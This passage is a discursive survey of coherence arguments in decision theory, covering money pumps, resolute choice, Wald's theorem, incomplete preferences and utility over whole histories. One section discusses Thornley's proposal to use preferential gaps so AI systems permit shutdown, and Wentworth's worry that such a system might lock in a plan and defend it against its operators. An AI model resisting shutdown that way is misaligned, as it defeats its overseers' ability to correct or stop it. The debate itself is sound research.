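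Foresight stops this pump as well. A player who knows she will move the switch back after tails has no reason to pay the first cent. Gustafsson repairs the argument by charging her to prevent her own later choice. Suppose the switch starts at risky, and before the toss she can pay $100 to lock it there. If she doesn't pay and the coin lands tails, she may move it to safe for free. She has three plans:

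| Plan | Heads (50%) | Tails and the gamble wins (45%) | Tails and the gamble loses (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the lock | −$100 | $4,999,900 | −$100 |
| Don't pay, leave the switch at risky | $0 | $5,000,000 | $0 |
| Don't pay, move the switch to safe after tails | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

She predicts that after tails she would move the switch to safe. So if she doesn't pay, she expects a 50% chance of $1 million. She would rather have a 45% chance of $5 million, even with $100 less, so she pays for the lock. But paying leaves her $100 worse off in every column than not paying and leaving the switch alone.

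This pump needs fewer assumptions than Gustafsson's pump for transitivity, and it doesn't need completeness. However, it only rules out a strict reversal of preference, as in Allais's case. To derive the form of independence that expected utility requires, Gustafsson also has to assume completeness, transitivity and a further principle about gambles in which one prize becomes slightly worse.

Gustafsson's argument for continuity has a different weakness. Someone who likes two candy bars better than one, but would not accept any risk of sudden death for the second bar, violates continuity. She would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however small. An exploiter can collect that sum in return for something that almost certainly makes no difference. But the risk she removes is real, so she gets something for her money, and her plan isn't dominated. He admits that the principle he uses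 here may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what one could keep for free.

### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

Whether a pump works depends on how the agent makes a series of choices. A *myopic* agent treats each choice as if it were her only one. A *sophisticated* agent predicts her later choices by backward induction and takes them as given. A *resolute* agent adopts a plan at the start and carries it out, even where she would choose differently without a plan.

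| | Three $50 taxi rides | $50 to make the driver go away | $100 to lock the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | pays $150 and ends up in F | refuses to pay and takes the free ride to J | refuses to pay and moves the switch after tails |
| Sophisticated | pays $50 and stays in J | pays $50 and stays in F | pays $100 |
| Resolute | can plan to stay in F, and does | can plan to stay in F, and does | leaves the switch at risky for free |

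The myopic traveller loses money to the simple driver but gets a free ride from the clever one. The sophisticated agent avoids the simple pump but pays in both repaired versions. A resolute agent with a suitable plan avoids all three pumps. She can still violate independence, because if she were offered a choice between $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, with no coin toss beforehand, she would take the million.

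### Hammond's derivation and the reply

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond derived independence without appealing to an exploiter. He started from how an agent would behave in every possible decision tree, where a tree shows choices and chance events in the order they occur. He assumed that what she does at each choice depends only on the part of the tree still ahead of her. He also assumed that she ends up with the same lottery in any two trees that make the same lotteries available, however the trees arrange the choices and chance events.

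The switch shows how independence follows. In one tree, a coin is tossed first, and if it lands tails, the player chooses between $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. Only that choice remains, so she decides as she would if there had been no toss, and takes the million. Before the toss, she therefore has a 50% chance of $1 million. In another tree, she chooses at the start between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. Both trees offer the same two lotteries, so she must choose the 50% chance of $1 million here too, though most people in Allais's case do not.

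Hammond's assumptions also give a complete and transitive ranking, and adding continuity gives expected utility. But the assumptions are strong, and in 1989 Mark Machina rejected the idea that a choice depends only on what lies ahead. He returned to the mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. If Abbie wins, Ben can point out that his mother prefers a toss to simply giving Abbie the treat, and ask her to toss again. She can reasonably refuse because he has already had his chance. Her reason depends on a part of the decision tree that is now out of reach, so it would be lost if she considered only what lies ahead. Similarly, a player who has already borne a 50% risk of getting nothing may take that risk into account when she decides what to do after tails.

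Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990 by comparing results. A resolute player gets the 45% chance of $5 million and keeps her $100, while a sophisticated player with the same initial preferences pays $100 for the same chance. If losing money counts against an agent, this comparison favors resolute choice.

The disputed premise, which Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*, is that whether an option is rational at some point does not depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. He distinguishes six accounts of resolute choice and rejects them all. If the player leaves the switch at risky although she now prefers the million, she chooses against her own preference, which he considers irrational. If adopting the plan changed her preferences, she escaped the pump only by giving up the preferences it was meant to discredit. If adopting the plan made her unable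 to touch the switch, she used an option that was not in the original tree, and the exploiter could charge for it. If she cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, she gives weight to something that no longer matters, like someone who sits through a bad film because she has paid for the ticket.

These objections have force for a person deciding what to do at the switch. But the argument at the beginning of this section was about avoiding loss, and the resolute player loses nothing. Her critics must assume that after tails she ought to reconsider and ignore the risk she has already taken, but she rejects that assumption. Engineers can also build a machine that chooses a plan once and then follows it, like the settler with her card. A competent agent can therefore avoid dominated plans without obeying independence, so separability needs its own support. One practical advantage of separability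 is that an agent who looks only ahead can plan by working backwards from the end, as in the Bellman equation, without keeping a record of every risk she has run.

### Wald's complete class theorem

Yudkowsky regards a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald as the real argument for expected utility, though he says he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. Of the established results, it is the closest to the claim that anyone who avoids dominated plans maximises expected utility.

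In its simplest form, the theorem concerns an agent who doesn't know which of finitely many states of nature is actual. She has finitely many plans, each specifying what to do after each possible observation. Each plan has a numerical payoff in each state. She may choose between plans at random, in which case her payoff in each state is the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities of being chosen. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. According to the theorem, a plan is undominated if and only if it has the highest expected payoff for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states.

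Suppose a traveller knows that either the buses or the trains are on strike, but not which. Going to the bus stop has a payoff of 10 if the buses are running and 0 if they aren't. Going to the station has a payoff of 10 if the trains are running and 0 if they aren't. Walking has a payoff of 4 either way. Whatever probabilities she has, either the bus stop or the station has an expected payoff of at least 5, so walking is never best. Neither of them dominates walking, because each does worse than walking if its own service is on strike. But tossing a coin to decide between them has an average payoff of 5 whichever service is on strike, so it dominates walking.

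The example also shows how much the theorem assumes. The payoffs 10, 4 and 0 are given from the start, so the agent already has a complete ranking of outcomes and a numerical scale for them. She counts the coin toss as 5, so she already averages utilities when she knows the odds. The theorem adds that she must treat unknown odds the same way, as if she had probabilities for them. An agent whose preferences between lotteries violate independence, as in the Allais paradox, doesn't meet these conditions, so the theorem can't show that avoiding dominated plans would force her to change those preferences.

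### Plans without a last number

With infinitely many options, even someone who obeys every axiom may be unable to avoid a dominated plan. Gustafsson discusses an endless series of offers, each giving the agent more money than the last. She can stop at any time and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer, she must give it all back and pay a fee. Whenever she stops, she would have done better to stop one offer later, and never stopping is worse than refusing at the start, so every plan is dominated. Gustafsson therefore treats paying for what one could have kept for free as a sign of irrationality, but doesn't treat failing to collect a sure gain as one. The second premise of the original argument needs the same restriction.

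*Let's look for coherence theorems*, another online essay, describes a game with the opposite problem, in which a plan is undominated but does not maximise expected utility for any probabilities and utilities. Somebody has hidden a positive whole number. The player can either decline to play, in which case nothing happens, or pick a positive whole number herself. She loses if she picks the hidden number and wins otherwise. (In the essay she counts upwards for as long as she likes and then stops, so that each turn has only a few options.) She prefers winning to declining and declining to losing, but the rules don't specify by how much, so winning might mean a cookie and losing might mean death.

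Declining is undominated, because any plan to play means picking some number k, and if the hidden number is k, she loses, which is worse than declining.

To show that declining never maximises expected utility, let a be the utility of winning minus the utility of declining, and let b be the utility of declining minus the utility of losing. Both are positive. If P(k) is her probability that the hidden number is k, then picking k instead of declining changes her expected utility by

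(1 − P(k)) × a − P(k) × b = a − P(k) × (a + b).

This is positive whenever P(k) is less than a/(a + b). Her probabilities for all the numbers add up to at most 1, so only finitely many numbers can have a probability of a/(a + b) or more. There are infinitely many numbers, so some k has a smaller probability, and picking it is better than declining. For example, if losing is 999 times as bad as winning is good, she needs a number with a probability below 1/1,000, and any 1,001 numbers must include at least one.

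The proof requires that the numbers have no limit. Suppose instead that the hidden number had to be between 1 and 10, and that a player thought all ten equally likely. If losing was at least nine times as bad for the player as winning was good, declining would maximise the player's expected utility.

A reader of the essay objected that its test is too lenient. Someone who turns down every bet she could lose, however good the odds, will never follow a dominated plan in this game, but she still seems to be making a mistake. The author replied that a coherence theorem should establish, among other things, that odds exist, so we can't use them to judge her.

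The objection does succeed if, as Wald's theorem assumes, the player has a fixed utility for each outcome and is willing to average over known chances. If losing is 999 times as bad as winning is good, she can put 1,001 numbered balls in a bag and play the number she draws. Whatever the hidden number is, her chance of losing is at most 1 in 1,001 and her expected utility is higher than if she had declined, so declining is dominated. A player who thinks no chance of winning is worth any risk of losing will also reject the bag, but she violates continuity, the axiom for which Gustafsson could not find a true money pump.

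## Agents that leave some options unranked

Gustafsson's arguments for the full versions of transitivity and independence assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent that leaves some options unranked. No utility function can describe such an agent, because a utility function gives every option a number, and any two numbers can be ranked. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who comments online as EJT, argued that such an agent need never follow a dominated plan. If he is right, an agent can avoid dominated plans without maximising expected utility.

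### Ties and gaps

Suppose someone has to choose between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. She has no preference, but if we add a bill to one pot, she prefers that pot. In another of Thornley's examples, she has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. Again she has no preference, but she may still have none if we add a dollar to the egg.

She is indifferent between the pots, which means each is at least as good as the other. She has a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album, which means neither is at least as good as the other. Slightly improving one option always turns indifference into a preference, but a preferential gap can remain.

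Defenders of completeness often say that people make a choice in the end, but she could pick at random whether the options were tied or unranked. Savage found ties and gaps hard to tell apart. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), he chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to", which is automatically complete because nobody prefers each of two options to the other. But for her this relation isn't transitive. She doesn't prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, or the album to the egg, but she does prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg.

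An agent may leave options unranked because they are unclear or because comparing them would take too long. Watching someone pick one option from each menu is not enough to detect these gaps. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment that let people select several options from each menu, to distinguish preference, indifference and indecision. Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, found that testing whether people's choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard if the observer can't decide which menus they face.

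### Several utility functions for one agent

Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a utility function can still describe part of such an agent's preferences. Whenever she prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility doesn't imply that she prefers it. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave a full description by using a set of utility functions. If her preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a set U such that

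L is at least as good as M exactly when Σ L(x) u(x) ≥ Σ M(x) u(x) for every u in U.

Suppose two utility functions describe the egg's owner, and that each extra dollar adds 0.01 to both:

| Prize | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 5 |
| Album | 5 | 10 |
| Painting | 7 | 7 |

The egg is better on the first utility and the album on the second, so she has a gap. Adding a dollar to the egg raises its utilities to 10.01 and 5.01, but the gap remains. Adding $500 instead raises them to 15 and 10, which closes the gap because the egg is then better than the album on the first utility and equal on the second. If U contained only one function, she would have no gaps.

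When the probabilities aren't given, the set that represents the agent's preferences has to cover beliefs as well as utilities. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau dropped completeness from a version of Savage's theory and obtained a convex set of expected utilities, in which the value of a prize may depend on the state of nature.

Because these representations keep independence, an agent can prefer a lottery to an option without preferring any of the lottery's prizes to that option. The owner has a gap between the egg and the painting, and another between the album and the painting. But she prefers a coin toss between the egg and the album to the painting, because the toss has an expected utility of 7.5 on both functions. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers such a preference implausible. He proposes the axiom that anyone who prefers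 one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. He proves that with enough gaps this axiom conflicts with independence, and he develops a theory that keeps the axiom and gives up independence.

In another disputed case, a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and somebody adds a dollar to the left box. Both utility functions favour the left box because it offers the same chances of slightly better prizes. But the owner knows that if she saw inside, she would not prefer the left box's contents to the right's. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she should take the left box. That fits the multi-utility rule, but the disagreement shows that which prizes she leaves unranked doesn't determine how she should rank gambles over them.

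### The egg, the album and a lost dollar

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The owner starts with the egg, which she can keep or swap for the album. If she swaps, she can then keep the album or swap it for the egg minus a dollar.

She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she may make the first swap. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so she may make the second. The complaint is that if she makes both, she has followed a dominated plan, because she ends with the egg minus a dollar when she could have kept the egg and the dollar. Philosophers usually write A for the egg, A− for the egg minus a dollar and B for the album.

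In Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms, the agent's preferences lead her to the loss. Here they only permit it, since she could also refuse either swap without going against her preferences. Thornley proposed that she adopt a rule of never choosing an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. She turns down the egg when she swaps it for the album. She ranks the egg minus a dollar below the egg, so she keeps the album.

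Thornley argues that the rule never makes her choose against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades will be on offer, and she can predict her later choices by backward induction.

Suppose she can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z, and she goes on. At least one of Y and Z must then be not worse than X, or she would have foreseen ending up with something worse and taken X. Now suppose the rule forces her to act against a preference. Then it must forbid the option she prefers, say Y, and leave her with Z. The rule forbids Y only if she prefers X to Y. She also prefers Y to Z, so by transitivity she prefers X to Z. Both later options are then worse than X, which contradicts the first step. Thornley says the proof extends easily to larger decision trees.

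The rule still conflicts with decision-tree separability. If the owner had simply found the album in an attic, she would have been free to swap it for the egg minus a dollar. But Gustafsson's complaint that a resolute agent must sometimes choose against her preference doesn't apply. Thornley notes in a later comment that this does happen to a resolute agent with circular preferences, but an agent with gaps uses her past plan only to decide between options that her preferences leave open. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley also concludes that agents with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time, based on a puzzle about choosing between a scuba holiday and a safari.

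### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved more general results. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if they never permit it to accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. An agent that meets both conditions is invulnerable. The owner without Thornley's rule is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

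Petersen assumes only that no circle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference, so preferences need not be transitive. For such agents, Richard Bradley had proposed a rule for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which he named Strong Maximality. The agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another, then any remaining option that is exactly as good as an eliminated one. If X is better than Y, Y is exactly as good as Z, and X and Z are unranked, only X survives.

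Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality adds a condition for sequences of choices. The agent may pick any plan that is acceptable now, unless a plan available earlier strictly dominated it then. In the egg example, both remaining plans are acceptable once the owner has the album. But keeping the egg earlier dominated the plan to swap twice, so she can only keep the album.

The theorems cover several ways of planning ahead. A "naive" agent picks its favourite plan at each step and assumes that it will carry the plan out. If it uses Petersen's rule, it never ends up with a plan that another dominates, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A sophisticated agent that combines the rule with backward induction avoids dominated plans even without this restriction. Backward induction with ordinary Strong Maximality doesn't guarantee this, because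 it compares only the options at each step.

Petersen then asks whether repeated use of the rule would gradually fill the gaps, a process he calls "trammelling". He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. He argues that whenever the agent knows all its possible choices in advance, or at least their probabilities, every plan that was acceptable at the start stays acceptable until the agent picks one.

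If the agent meets possibilities it had never considered, some gaps in its ranking can effectively close. For example, an owner who turned down the egg with $5 in favour of the album must later keep the album if a surprise offer lets her swap it for the egg with $3. Petersen proves a limit on this process when the options fall into classes, with every option comparable to all others in its class and to none outside it. The agent can then always choose arbitrarily between at least as many options as there are classes. The egg and the album don't meet this condition, because both are comparable to the egg with $500. The limit therefore applies better to an agent designed with strict classes than to someone who would rank two such options if enough money were added to one of them.

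### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley also claimed that "there are no coherence theorems", meaning proofs that an agent is liable to follow dominated plans unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey do not mention dominated plans. Dutch book arguments, in which someone with inconsistent probabilities accepts bets that guarantee a loss, restrict beliefs but not preferences. Wald's complete class theorem does mention dominated plans, but it assumes complete preferences. Thornley thinks Omohundro's 2007 derivation failed at the same point, because Omohundro treated non-circular preferences as if they ranked every option.

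One critic replied with a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any world to any other, and no circular series of moves costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from 2 to 3, it must demand money to move from 3 to 1, since otherwise the three moves would form a money pump. The critic conceded that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds, but argued that all theorems have assumptions and that an informal summary can't list every one.

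Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cyclic preferences. The two eventually agreed on nearly all the mathematics, but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or merely left out an assumption. Thornley's definition is narrow, and the theorems he lists are relevant to coherence for agents that already rank everything. But completeness is too important to leave out of a summary. Writers who predict that any competent agent will maximise expected utility need a reason to expect that it will rank every pair of options.

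### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, once defended incomplete preferences. He imagined an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, because it works like a committee in which every member has a veto. One member prefers pepperoni and the other mushroom, so one of them vetoes any swap. The members' utility functions form a set like Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's. The economist Truman Bewley had proposed a similar rule, under which an agent leaves the default only for something it prefers. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes this rule as inertia. Wentworth's main example was financial markets, because no trader has to accept a trade that makes him worse off.

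He later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such a committee can do better by agreeing on a complete ranking in advance. In their example, the two share a pizza and start with plain cheese, which both like least. In a simplified version, they get two offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy, and accept an offer only if both prefer it to what they have.

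Suppose they sign a contract before the first offer. Wentworth will let them swap mushroom for anchovy, and Lorell will let them swap anchovy for pepperoni. Their shared ranking is now pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Counting the nine possible pairs of offers gives these results:

| Final pizza | Lorell's utility | Wentworth's utility | Chance with vetoes | Chance with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
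| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 3/9 | 3/9 |

If the offers are mushroom and then anchovy, Wentworth loses one unit of utility under the contract. If they are anchovy and then pepperoni, Lorell loses one. But each gains two units when the other loses one, so both expected utilities rise from 19/9 to 20/9. Overall, the contract replaces some chance of mushroom with the same chance of pepperoni, which both prefer.

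If pepperoni is instead twice as likely to be on offer as mushroom, Lorell would have to give way twice as often as Wentworth. They can then agree to draw a random number so that Lorell gives up his veto with probability one half, which again keeps the chance of anchovy the same.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and leaves a third unranked against both. Such a gap remains even when one of the unranked options is slightly improved. If an agent has no such gaps, its unranked options can have the same utility, and a utility function describes its preferences. They conclude that avoiding dominated plans does imply utility maximisation.

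The argument needs several further assumptions, many of which Wentworth and Lorell list. The members must be able to bind themselves to the contract and must agree about the chances of future offers. Every relevant trade must have some chance of occurring. The argument also assumes that members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they vote on a trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could happen if a designer, evolution or a training process shaped the preferences of an agent that doesn't plan ahead. One commenter added that trades must be reversible and frequent, which isn't true if the trade is one member's life for the other's.

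### Planning with gaps

Thornley replied that the vetoes, not the gaps, cause the loss. He proposed a broader version of his rule, the Caprice Rule. The agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one, and picks arbitrarily from the rest. If the owner knows she can swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, she can't just keep the egg. She makes the first swap, then either keeps the album or trades it for the egg and the dollar. In the pizza example, a planner following the rule would reject the vetoes because the contract is better on both utility functions.

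Wentworth objected that an agent that looks ahead may not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that the agent can treat a trade as a lottery. If there is an even chance that the sweetened egg will be offered later, and the owner would then take it with probability p, accepting the album now gives her a p/2 chance of ending up with the sweetened egg and otherwise leaves her with the album. She compares this lottery with keeping the egg. An agent that has no idea better trades are coming may miss a gain, but it has no reason to change its preferences.

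Wentworth raised a more serious objection in a discussion of Petersen's results. He argued that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan, so all the trammelling happens at once. The mathematics behind the complete class theorem supports this objection. If an agent has finitely many plans and utility functions and can choose between plans at random, every undominated plan maximises some weighted average of those utility functions. An observer who watches the agent carry out one such plan therefore can't rule out that it is maximising a single utility function.

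The gaps show in the agent's choices when it starts afresh, with no memory of what it chose before. Suppose it picks the album over the egg plus a dollar on one occasion, and the egg over the album plus a dollar on another. If one utility function over prizes explained both choices, it would have to satisfy album ≥ egg + $1 > egg ≥ album + $1 > album, which is impossible because it ranks the album above itself. A set of utility functions permits both choices, and neither plan is dominated.

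Thornley gives another example in his comments, in which an agent swaps A for B, swaps back, and then refuses to swap A for an improved B. He says complete preferences can't produce this behaviour. That is true if each swap shows which item the agent would rather end up with. But an agent with complete preferences could also make these choices if it ranks A highest and knows it can swap back, because it loses nothing by holding B for a while.

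Thornley cares about the dispute because he hopes to use gaps to build AI systems that let people shut them down. Suppose a system prefers one result of staying on to another. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between shutdown and at most one of these results, so it has a reason to cause or prevent shutdown when it expects the other. Gaps between shutdown and both results would remove that reason. Wentworth worries that a system with these gaps would, when switched on, pick a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button or one in which nobody does, and then defend that plan against its operators.

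Petersen answers that if both plans are acceptable at the start, the system has no reason to make either more likely, and that Thornley's proposal includes further rules for how it must choose. He acknowledges that he has not yet formalised an agent that follows all of these rules. His theorems therefore show that gaps don't have to make an agent worse off, but they don't show that an agent with gaps would leave the button alone. Other critics say that anyone who can build an agent with gaps can build an equally capable one without them, and that the one without gaps will often be simpler. This doesn't contradict the theorems, but it is a reason to doubt that gaps will appear unless designers aim for them.

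### What the agent has to remember

Thornley's rule makes an agent's choices depend on options it has already turned down. Suppose two people both hold the album and can swap it for the egg minus a dollar. One found the album in an attic, and the other gave up the egg for it. The rule allows the first person to swap but forbids the second, even though they are in the same state if a state consists only of what someone holds and what is on offer.

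An agent whose policy depends only on that state has to avoid the pump another way, by always refusing at least one of the swaps. If it swaps the egg for the album with probability p, and the album for the egg minus a dollar with probability q, it loses the dollar with probability p × q, which is zero only if p or q is zero. The committee with vetoes refuses both swaps. It needs to know only what it currently holds, but it also misses the chance to gain a dollar when the second swap offers the egg plus a dollar.

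Adding refused offers to the state makes Thornley's rule a function of the current state again. The agent doesn't have to remember every offer. If it has refused both the egg and the egg with a dollar, it only has to remember the egg with a dollar, because anything worse than the egg is also worse than that. When every prize is the egg or the album plus some money, the agent only has to remember the best egg offer and the best album offer it has refused. Two agents holding the same album can then be in different states because their histories differ.

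## Utility over whole histories

An agent that remembers the offers it has refused bases its choices on its history, and it can also have preferences about that history. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) calls histories the most general definition of an outcome, because all an agent knows about an outcome is the actions it has taken and the observations it has received.

Almost any agent is coherent if its utility function can be defined over whole histories. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that every policy is optimal for some utility function of this kind. If he is right, knowing that a capable AI system maximises such a function is not enough to predict that it will pursue goals.

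### Shah's construction

For any policy that prescribes exactly one action after each possible sequence of events, Shah's utility function gives the agent 1 point for every step at which it takes the prescribed action and 0 for every other step. An agent that follows the policy gets a point at every step. The probabilities in the world make no difference, because the agent can take the prescribed action whatever has happened.

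A stricter version gives a utility of 1 to each history in which every action is the prescribed one, and 0 to all other histories.

The loop traveller always takes the bus. Over three steps from F, the strict version assigns 1 to the journey F, J, B, F and 0 to the other seven. Shah's version counts her rides, so the loop scores 3, the settler's journey F, J, J, J scores 1, and sitting in F throughout scores 0. Neither function is constant, so the loop traveller is coherent over histories. She is still coherent if a taxi driver charges her $50 a ride. She finishes $150 poorer, but neither function depends on money, so her utility is unchanged.

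The two versions can rank actions differently when the agent's actions affect how long the journey lasts. Suppose a journey ends after three steps, or earlier if the traveller reaches J. Her policy is to take the first bus out of F, but to stay in F for good if she ever misses it. If she follows the policy, she reaches J in one step and earns one point. If she misses the bus on purpose, she earns nothing at the first step and then two points for staying in F as the policy prescribes. Shah's version therefore favours missing the bus. The strict version does not, and neither does a function from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), which gives 0 for any action the policy might take and −1 for any other.

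| Utility function | Takes the first bus | Misses it, then stays in F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each prescribed action | 1 | 2 |
| 1 if every action is the prescribed one | 1 | 0 |
| −1 for each action that isn't prescribed | 0 | −1 |

Shah's version has a different problem when journeys never end. Someone who misses one bus and then rides forever collects infinitely many points, as does someone who never misses one. Discounting fixes this; with γ = 0.9, a perfect record scores 10 and any other record scores less. The penalties need no discounting, because a perfect record scores 0 and every other record scores less.

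If a policy depends only on the current city, each penalty depends only on that city and the action. Whole histories are needed when the policy depends on the past, as it does for the traveller who gives up after missing a bus.

### A traveller who tosses a coin

Suppose a traveller tosses a coin at every stop to decide whether to stay or ride. She might take either action at any stop, so no action is penalised and all eight histories score 0. Every policy is therefore optimal, including hers.

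No other non-constant utility function over histories would make tossing the coin optimal either. The buses are reliable, so she could have guaranteed any of the eight journeys by choosing its actions directly. Tossing the coin gives each journey a probability of 1/8, so her expected utility is the average of the eight utilities. That average equals the highest utility only if all eight are the same. Since constant utility functions don't count, her policy is not coherent over histories, which makes it an exception to the claim that every policy is.

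If she tosses the coin only in F and always rides from J and B, a non-constant function that penalises staying in J or B does fit. But the loop traveller also maximises it, as does anyone who rides from J and B and tosses a biased coin in F. The function rules out staying in J or B but doesn't determine how often she takes each action in F. Only a deterministic policy can be the sole optimum, so a traveller who thought tossing a coin better than either action would need a utility function over policies.

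Shah's example is a robot that twitches because a random number generator drives its motors. He describes it as maximising a utility function that gives 1 to exactly the twitches it makes. This works if the numbers count as part of the history, since "twitch left after a 7" is a deterministic rule. Likewise, the traveller is coherent if her history records how each coin landed. Whether a random agent is coherent therefore depends on whether the observer includes the random outcomes in its history.

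### Maurice stays at home

Philosophers had discussed the same difficulty decades earlier as the problem of *fine individuation*, the question of how finely a theory of choice may divide outcomes. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains to stay at home.

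Maurice's preferences go in a circle, yet he has a sensible explanation for them. The usual defence is to split "home" into two outcomes, according to which alternative he turned down. His ranking is then transitive, with staying home when the alternative was Rome first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying home when the alternative was mountaineering last.

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) shows that the defence works for everybody, including people with no explanation for their preferences. Its example is Herb, who cares only about the return on his shares. Herb picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat, simply because he hates certain shares when he sees them next to certain others. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are separate outcomes, Herb is as consistent as Maurice.

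The same is true of the loop traveller. She most prefers being in F when she could have gone to B, followed by being in B, being in J, and being in F when she could have gone to J. A history already contains these distinctions because it shows which city she was in at each step, and therefore which bus she could have taken. Moving from cities to histories has the same effect on her preferences as splitting "home" has on Maurice's.

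Dreier's point that choices alone can't reveal circular preferences therefore applies to her too. He added in *Rational preference* that two offers of the same option also come at different times. Shah later recommended the paper as a deeper treatment of his own argument.

### Differences that justify a preference

Broome's remedy was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, Maurice may divide "home" into two outcomes. Herb wants only a high return, and the name of the rejected company doesn't change the return, so he may not divide "Fiat". Broome also considered letting people draw any distinction they like but requiring them to be indifferent where nothing justifies a preference, a rule Herb would also break.

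The drawback is that somebody must decide which preferences are justified, a judgment decision theory was supposed to avoid. *Can a Humean be moderate?*, an essay Broome published two years after his book, describes a view derived from David Hume, on which no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, which is how most people understand the axioms. Broome argued that this position is unstable because the axioms permit every pattern of choice unless there is a rule about outcomes, and any such rule implies that some individual preferences are irrational.

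It is also hard to say what counts as a justification. In Filipović's variation, Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to split "home", Herb's hatred may be a good enough reason to split "Fiat". On Broome's account, a difference matters if it changes how good the outcome is. But to know whether Maurice's feeling makes staying at home worse, one first has to decide whether he can reasonably treat the two days at home differently.

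Dreier suggests asking people whether they really draw such distinctions, which avoids judging Maurice's values. Dreier would ask Maurice to compare mountaineering with "home when the alternative was Rome". Nobody can face that choice, but if Maurice prefers home, he really does care what he is turning down. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, answers with a woman called Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for other reasons. She loves skiing more than being at home, and Rome more than skiing, but she would be homesick in Rome if she knew she could have stayed at home. Her reasons are as good as Maurice's, but she fails Dreier's test because she distinguishes two versions of Rome rather than two versions of home. Dreier could ask about every possible distinction, but an agent would then have to settle a great many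 imaginary comparisons to prove that it was rational.

Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description of everything relevant to the agent and provides no way to judge whether that description is right. Filipović prefers to stop dividing outcomes further and to accept that transitivity is required only in some domains. Filipović's suggestion is more practical for machines. Someone who builds a trading program knows that returns are what matter, and can fault the program for trading in circles. But trading in circles is a fault only relative to the builder's list of outcomes, and a different builder might have wanted the program to do something else.

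### Choices the agent never had to make

Some of Shah's critics replied that the construction looks powerful only because we usually see a single run of an agent's behaviour, and that the full policy, which includes what the agent would choose in situations it never faces, gives an observer much more to test. Shah agreed that with this information the claim that an agent maximises expected utility would no longer be empty.

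He conceded too much, because his construction begins with the full policy. For each of the 128 deterministic policies over three steps from F, the penalties define a utility function over the eight histories. At each of the seven decision points, the prescribed action leads to a higher score than the alternative. This holds even at points the agent can reach only by departing from its policy, because past penalties are the same whatever it does next.

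The strict version does worse if the loop traveller misses her first bus by accident. Every history still open to her then has a utility of 0, so the strict version gives her no reason to take the next bus rather than stay. With penalties, she still does best by riding. Someone who knew only the strict version might wrongly think that unobserved behaviour could refute the construction.

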